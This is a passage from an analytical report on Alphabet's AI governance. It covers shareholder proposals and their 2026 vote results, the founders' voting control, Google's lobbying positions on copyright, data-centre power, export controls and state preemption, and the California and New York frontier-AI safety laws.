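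The investors argued that when several committees share responsibility and no charter mentions AI, nobody is clearly responsible for spotting problems and reporting them upwards. They pointed to Google's revision of the AI Principles in February 2025, which left shareholders wondering whether the board had known about it. They also cited Microsoft and Meta, which have written AI into a committee's charter, and a survey by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, which found that 63% of the S&P 100, a group of the largest American companies, had assigned AI to a particular committee.

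The board replied that AI affects too much of Alphabet's business for one committee to oversee. Its proxy statement said that the full board regularly discusses AI strategy and is responsible for AI risks, including human rights risks. The Risk and Compliance Committee helps with AI risks "as needed", the Audit Committee covers finance and infrastructure, and the compensation committee covers AI talent. The board argued that broad charters let committees be "nimble and flexible as these risks arise and evolve".

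The board is right that AI is hard to separate from the rest of Alphabet, but the proposal would still have let the full board and other committees deal with it. It would also have given one group of directors a duty to oversee AI that they could not leave to others. The committee now considers AI "as needed", so its review depends on someone first noticing a need.

The board also cited its technical expertise, with the founders and Pichai as its leading examples. None of the three sits on the Audit Committee or the Risk and Compliance Committee. They form the Executive Committee, which held no meetings in 2025. They can help the board understand AI, but they are insiders, and Pichai runs the company the board is supposed to supervise.

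Still, recent history suggests that a line in a charter would achieve less than the investors hoped. The Audit Committee was responsible for human rights in February 2025, when Google dropped its bans on weapons and some surveillance. There is no public sign that the committee objected, and eight months later the board deleted the duty on its own. A charter can establish who is to blame for a lapse, but it cannot make directors resist management. The White House Accord calls for boards to scrutinise AI safety, so some group of Alphabet's directors will soon have to do it.

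### Investors' questions about government customers

Another group of investors wanted to know how governments use the technology Google sells them. Proposal 11, led by the Boston firm Zevin Asset Management, asked for a public report on how gaps in Alphabet's controls could let its products assist surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting. More than 40 investors who together manage $1.15 trillion backed it, according to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026). They held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of its market value. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, added weight to the proposal by announcing it would vote in favour.

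Marcela Pinilla of Zevin Asset Management told Nolan that investors wanted to know whether Google can see how a government uses its cloud and AI tools, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. The firm's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026) extended the question to the board's oversight. Alphabet does not disclose which contracts are risky enough to reach the directors, whether the directors see risk assessments for particular deployments, or how they check that safeguards work. The firm cited Project Nimbus, work connected with US immigration enforcement, and expansion in Saudi Arabia. It also listed Project Maven among Google's current customers, which is less convincing because Google declined to renew that contract in 2018.

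Alphabet answered that Google Cloud has its own launch processes, overseen by a risk council, and procedures for resisting unlawful or excessive government requests for customers' data. Those procedures apply when a government demands someone else's data, but the investors were asking mainly about governments that are themselves customers. Google also points out that it is not allowed to use cloud customers' data for its own purposes. That rule protects privacy but doesn't help Google find out what a customer is doing.

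### The votes of 5 June 2026

All ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting failed. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a supplier of data from company filings, takes the vote totals from the Form 8-K that Alphabet filed on 11 June. It also estimates the totals without Class B shares, which belong almost entirely to insiders and carry ten votes each, compared with one for ordinary Class A shares.

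| Proposal | Votes in favour | Support | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Report on water use and AI | 185 million | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| 11. Report on data controls, including government use | 744 million | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| 12. AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | 461 million | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| 13. Outside assessment of AI misinformation | 1,146 million | 9.3% | 28.6% |
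| 14. Report on the use of data for AI | 1,511 million | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| 7. One vote for every share | 3,847 million | 31.1% | 95.9% |

Shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes on Proposal 12, counting abstentions, and 461 million (3.7%) were in favour. Alphabet does not publish results by class of share, so this estimate of Class A support assumes that every Class B share voted against the proposal. Subtracting the 8.36 billion Class B votes leaves 4.01 billion, and 461 million is 11.5% of that. This is the maximum for Class A support, which would be lower if some Class B holders voted in favour or did not vote.

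Most other investors also opposed the AI oversight requested in Proposal 12, casting about 3.5 billion votes against it, so Page and Brin did not override them. Those investors did not always follow the board's advice, since almost all of them appear to have defied it on equal voting. The AI proposal with the most support among them came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group. The group asked for an annual report on the risks of using outside data improperly to build AI, but its proposal also fell well short of a majority of Class A votes.

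The same analysis suggests that Proposal 12 prompted Alphabet to create the Risk and Compliance Committee, but that is very unlikely, because the proposal complains about the charters that Alphabet adopted when it set up the committee.

### What the founders control

The founders' votes did not change the outcome of Proposal 12, but they would have been enough to defeat it even if every Class A holder had supported it. Page holds 27.4% of the voting power and Brin 25.3%, a combined 52.7%, while all Class A shares together carry 41.1%. Many employees have no vote because Alphabet pays them in Class C shares, which carry no voting rights.

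Class B shares also affect the election of the directors who oversee management. John Hennessy, the board's independent chair, won 85% of the vote in June, but only an estimated 53.8% excluding Class B shares.

Class B votes also affect which proposals shareholders can resubmit. Under the US securities regulator's rules, a company may exclude a repeated proposal that won too little support, and the lowest threshold is 5%. Proposal 11 narrowly cleared that threshold, but Proposal 12 won only 3.7%. It would probably have reached 5% if only Class A votes had counted.

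Alphabet defends the share structure by saying it protects the company from short-term pressure and lets it make large, slow investments such as its work on AI. The structure could also help safety, because Page and Brin could back a decision to delay a model or turn down a contract even if other investors objected to the lost revenue. But if Page and Brin opposed such a decision, the other investors would not have enough votes to force it.

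## What Google asks of lawmakers and how it lobbies

Employees and outside investors have little power to hold Google to its promises about AI, so government requirements matter a great deal. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), a 12-page answer to a public call for ideas for an AI Action Plan, set out what the company wanted from the Trump administration. Google filed it on 13 March 2025, and Kent Walker summarised it in a blog post. Google wrote that policymakers had given "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI and often ignored the harm done by misguided regulation.

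### Copyright and training data

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text and images, much of it under copyright. In the United States they rely on fair use, which allows some uses of protected works without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use (including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it makes something new), the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the work's market. Some other countries have specific exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections.

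Google asked the administration to support both kinds of rule. It argued that these rules let developers train on public material "without significantly impacting rightsholders" and avoid "often highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations". Google has a clear commercial interest in these rules, because without them it might have to pay for a vast amount of material that it now uses free of charge.

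Rights holders answer that a market for such licences already exists. Copyright Alliance (2026), an industry group, made this argument in a brief against OpenAI and added that courts should count lost licence fees as market harm. The second point is somewhat circular, because authors lose a fee only if the law entitles them to one. But Google's own deals make its complaint about negotiations less persuasive. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Defends AI Training As Fair Use In Governance Paper* that Google's June 2026 white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, still defends training on the public web as fair use while pointing to paid deals for specialised content. Google also told publishers it was testing ways to work with sites that keep AI answers fresh and accurate, according to Brooker (2026) in *Google accepts need for ‘new value exchange’ with publishers*.

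The white paper also points to tools that let website owners opt out. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that many creators will not discover that their work has been used, or understand the tools, until a commercial system has absorbed the work's value. An opt-out works best for a large publisher with technical staff and does little for a novelist whose book somebody else has put online.

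US courts have so far given developers only partial support:

- In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. Anthropic later settled with authors for $1.5 billion, which LexisNexis describes as the largest known copyright payout in US history.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, Meta won against thirteen authors who had produced no evidence of market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). Contreras (2026), a law professor, reads the decision as meaning that training will usually not be fair use, and puts Meta's win down to poor lawyering on the other side.
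- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (September 2026), a federal appeals court rejected fair use. Ross had trained a legal search engine on summaries from Westlaw, a rival's legal database. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) calls it the first appeals ruling of its kind.

The Ross decision may not threaten companies like Google much, although Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues for Copyright Alliance that it is a threat to them. Ross's tool did not generate text, and Ross copied a competitor to compete with it. The judges considered it an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. The ruling binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey,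 Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and the main cases against Google are in California and New York.

Neither case has reached a ruling on fair use. Authors and artists began the California case in July 2023. In September 2025 Judge Eumi Lee dismissed their claims about ten models and all claims against Alphabet itself, but let some claims continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). The two sides then disputed whether thousands of creators could sue together as a class. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) explains that Google's broad licences for material on its platforms could make it hard to group the claims. The judge had not decided that question by 19 October 2026, when both sides opposed a bid by textbook authors to lead a group of their own. PayAuthors' *Both Google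 and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026) gives 6 January 2027 as the date of the hearing on that bid.

The New York case, which Hachette, Cengage and other publishers and authors brought in July 2026, may be more dangerous for Google. They allege that Google trained Gemini on books they had supplied to Google Books, Play Books and Google Scholar (Southern, 2026, *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*). If so, Google cannot rely solely on the argument in its policy papers, which defend training on the open web. The complaint also quotes an alleged internal document that put the potential penalties in the tens to hundreds of billions of dollars (钟, 2026, *Google再遭出版商集体诉讼*). Google wants to move the case to California. A judge heard its arguments on 8 October and reserved her decision (PayAuthors, 2026, *Judge hears argument on Google's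 bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit*).

Google has found political sympathy for its position on copyright but has not secured a statute. In its March 2026 legislative recommendations, the White House said it believed that training AI models does not infringe copyright, but it left the question to the courts.

### Electricity for data centres

Google called a possible shortage of new power "the core constraint to expanding AI infrastructure in the near term". It cited a forecast that worldwide power demand from AI data centres would grow by nearly 40 gigawatts between 2024 and 2026. It asked for faster permits, more transmission lines, better-connected regional grids, and public help to reduce the risk of investing in new kinds of power generation.

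Alphabet needs power urgently because it is spending heavily on servers, which earn nothing without it. The company reported capital spending of $52.5 billion in 2024 and $91.4 billion in 2025, most of it on servers, data centres and network equipment. In February 2026 it told investors to expect $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, about double the 2025 figure. In December 2025 it agreed to buy Intersect, a developer of power plants and data centres, for $4.75 billion.

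The main objections concern cost and the climate. Utilities usually spread the cost of new lines and power stations across all their customers, so households can end up subsidising data centres. Google aims to halve its emissions from their 2019 level by 2030, but by its own count they were 51% above that level in 2024. Its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, though Google cut the emissions from powering them by 12%, largely by buying clean energy. Its request to the government does not mention emissions, and faster permits can speed up gas plants as well as wind farms.

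The federal government has largely agreed with Google. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised quicker permits, and President Trump signed an order on data centre permitting the same day. In March 2026 Google and other large developers signed a White House pledge to cover the cost of the power their data centres need. The pledge addresses the complaint about household bills, but it is another voluntary commitment.

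Local opposition has been harder to overcome. In its white paper, Google opposed bans on building data centres and preferred to settle conflicts by talking with communities, according to InternetUA's *Google закликала до «золотої середини» у регулюванні штучного інтелекту* (2026). On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures CNBC counted, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

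### Export controls and government purchasing

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. It capped how many advanced AI chips most countries could import, exempted 18 close allies, and continued to shut out China and other adversaries. Big American cloud companies could build abroad more freely if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and limited how much they placed in any one country under the cap.

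Google supported the aim but said that the rule could place "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", of which it is one. It wrote that export controls should be "balanced" and that the government should modernise the agency that enforces them and speed up licensing. But Anthropic, answering the same call, wanted to keep the rule and tighten it, because smugglers can route chips to China through third countries. That is a serious objection to Google's position, since a rule that covers only China does not stop a shell company from buying chips in a country without a cap. Better enforcement, which Google did ask for, might stop it, but that depends on a small agency tracing goods after they have left the United States.

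Google promised a detailed analysis by 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The cloud companies, Nvidia and several foreign governments had objected to it, so Google's filing was at most a small part of the reason. In December 2025 the administration went well beyond Google's request by agreeing to let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its stronger chips, to approved customers in China.

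Google also wanted the government to buy more AI, from several suppliers, and to act against "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices". It named no company, but Google Cloud has made the same complaint about Microsoft for years. Google recommended keeping the existing guidelines on "AI use restrictions" for national security work. Thirteen months later, it reportedly let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose.

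### State laws, liability and disclosure

Google asked the administration to support "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models", meaning that federal law would displace state laws affecting the most advanced models. Google argued that differing state rules would slow development and that national security is a federal matter. The request, if granted, would spare Google from complying with up to fifty sets of state rules for Gemini, but would leave states free to regulate, say, the use of AI in hiring. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) summarised the request too broadly, as preemption of state AI laws in general.

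If Congress displaces state laws before it agrees on a national standard, the most powerful models will have no binding safety rules. Google asked for a "unified national framework" but did not make preemption conditional on getting one.

Google proposed that liability for each step in a system's life should fall on whoever has most control over that step. It argued that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", because they often have "little to no visibility or control" over what a customer does. That is reasonable when an ordinary business customer ignores the instructions, but less so for frontier models, because the developer alone decides what the model will refuse to do and can foresee that some users will try to build weapons or attack computer networks. Google staff cited the same lack of visibility in 2026 when they opposed classified work.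 A developer that can't see misuse and isn't liable for it has little financial reason to worry about it.

Google opposed mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or help attackers bypass a model's protections. It suggested that governments instead encourage model cards and technical reports, which it called "already an industry norm". Twelve days later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which suggests that a company in a hurry will not follow the norm when it sets no deadline.

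Google wanted foreign governments to refrain from "regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models". It proposed that a developer's home government test a model for national security risks and that other countries accept the result. The United States now has voluntary testing of this kind, which Google used for Gemini 4 Carbon. The European Union has not agreed to accept test results from a developer's home government, and Google signed the EU's code of practice four months after the filing.

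### California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

The best test of these views is an earlier bill, California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply.

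Google opposed the bill, as did Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, some from Google DeepMind, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it applied to large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

The bill overlapped considerably with the commitments Google had signed in Seoul three months earlier, but it would have let a court decide whether Google had taken enough care. Someone could object to that in good faith, because "reasonable care" is a vague standard for a technology nobody fully understands, and a single state would have been setting rules for the whole country. But Google cannot have objected mainly to the safety measures themselves, because it had just promised several of them.

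California and New York then tried lighter laws.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Safety protocol and reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
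| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None |
| Outcome | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 53 mostly turns existing promises into law. A delay like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably violate it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for Alphabet. Even so, Google did not publicly endorse SB 53 or the RAISE Act, while Anthropic supported both. Google largely left the public argument to trade groups. TechNet and Chamber of Progress, which both have Google as a member or backer, opposed SB 53.

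Congress has been no more willing to give Google what it wants. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, a far wider measure than Google had requested in March. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt burdensome state laws and stop states from punishing developers for what third parties do with their models. The second recommendation is very close to Google's request on liability. The White House also opposed creating any new federal body to make AI rules.

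### Has Google changed its position?

In January 2020 Pichai wrote in the Financial Times that AI "needs to be regulated" and was "too important not to". He also wanted regulation to be proportionate and to build on existing law. In June 2023 Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred a "hub-and-spoke" approach to a new "Department of AI". Under this approach, a technical agency advises the regulators of health, finance and other sectors. Google repeated this preference in the 2025 filing. Its position had changed mainly in emphasis until it began to campaign against state and foreign rules and put much more stress on competition with other countries.

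In a June 2026 white paper, Google distinguishes frontier models from everyday AI and proposes a dedicated organisation for frontier models, the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes an "independent, federally overseen, industry-backed" body that would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. According to Lawfare, which interviewed Walker about the plan, FARO would be privately funded and staffed by technical experts. For everyday AI, Google proposes adapting existing laws.

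This is the first time Google has asked for a special regulator for frontier models. FARO would resemble FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. But brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA and can lose the right to trade, whereas developers could ignore FARO's standards if its audits stay voluntary. FARO may also hesitate to set standards that are expensive to meet, because the industry would fund it. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the proposals of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found a variety of ideas "without clear rules".

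### Lobbying and political money

US law requires companies to report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. Alphabet reports more than $10 million a year, which puts it among the larger corporate lobbyists in Washington, though it spends many times that on data centres each week.

These totals do not show how much Alphabet spent on AI lobbying. A company reports one sum and lists the subjects its lobbyists raised, without dividing the money among them. Alphabet's list also includes antitrust, privacy, tax and online safety. The government was trying to break up parts of its business during these years, so a rise in spending could come entirely from antitrust. Federal reports also leave out state lobbying, such as Google's opposition to SB 1047. They may also omit the 2025 filing, because the law does not treat a response to a public request for comments as a lobbying contact.

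Trade associations do more of the lobbying, and they file their own reports. Besides TechNet and Chamber of Progress, Google belongs to NetChoice, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026) defends fair use for AI training and calls the litigation against OpenAI the most important opportunity yet to resolve the question. Google is not a defendant in that litigation, but it would benefit if OpenAI won.

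Google has been less conspicuous than some rivals in AI election spending. It was not a founding donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws. The fund started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Google gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration in January 2025, as did several other technology companies, but such gifts buy general goodwill, and there is no way to tell how much of the money relates to AI.
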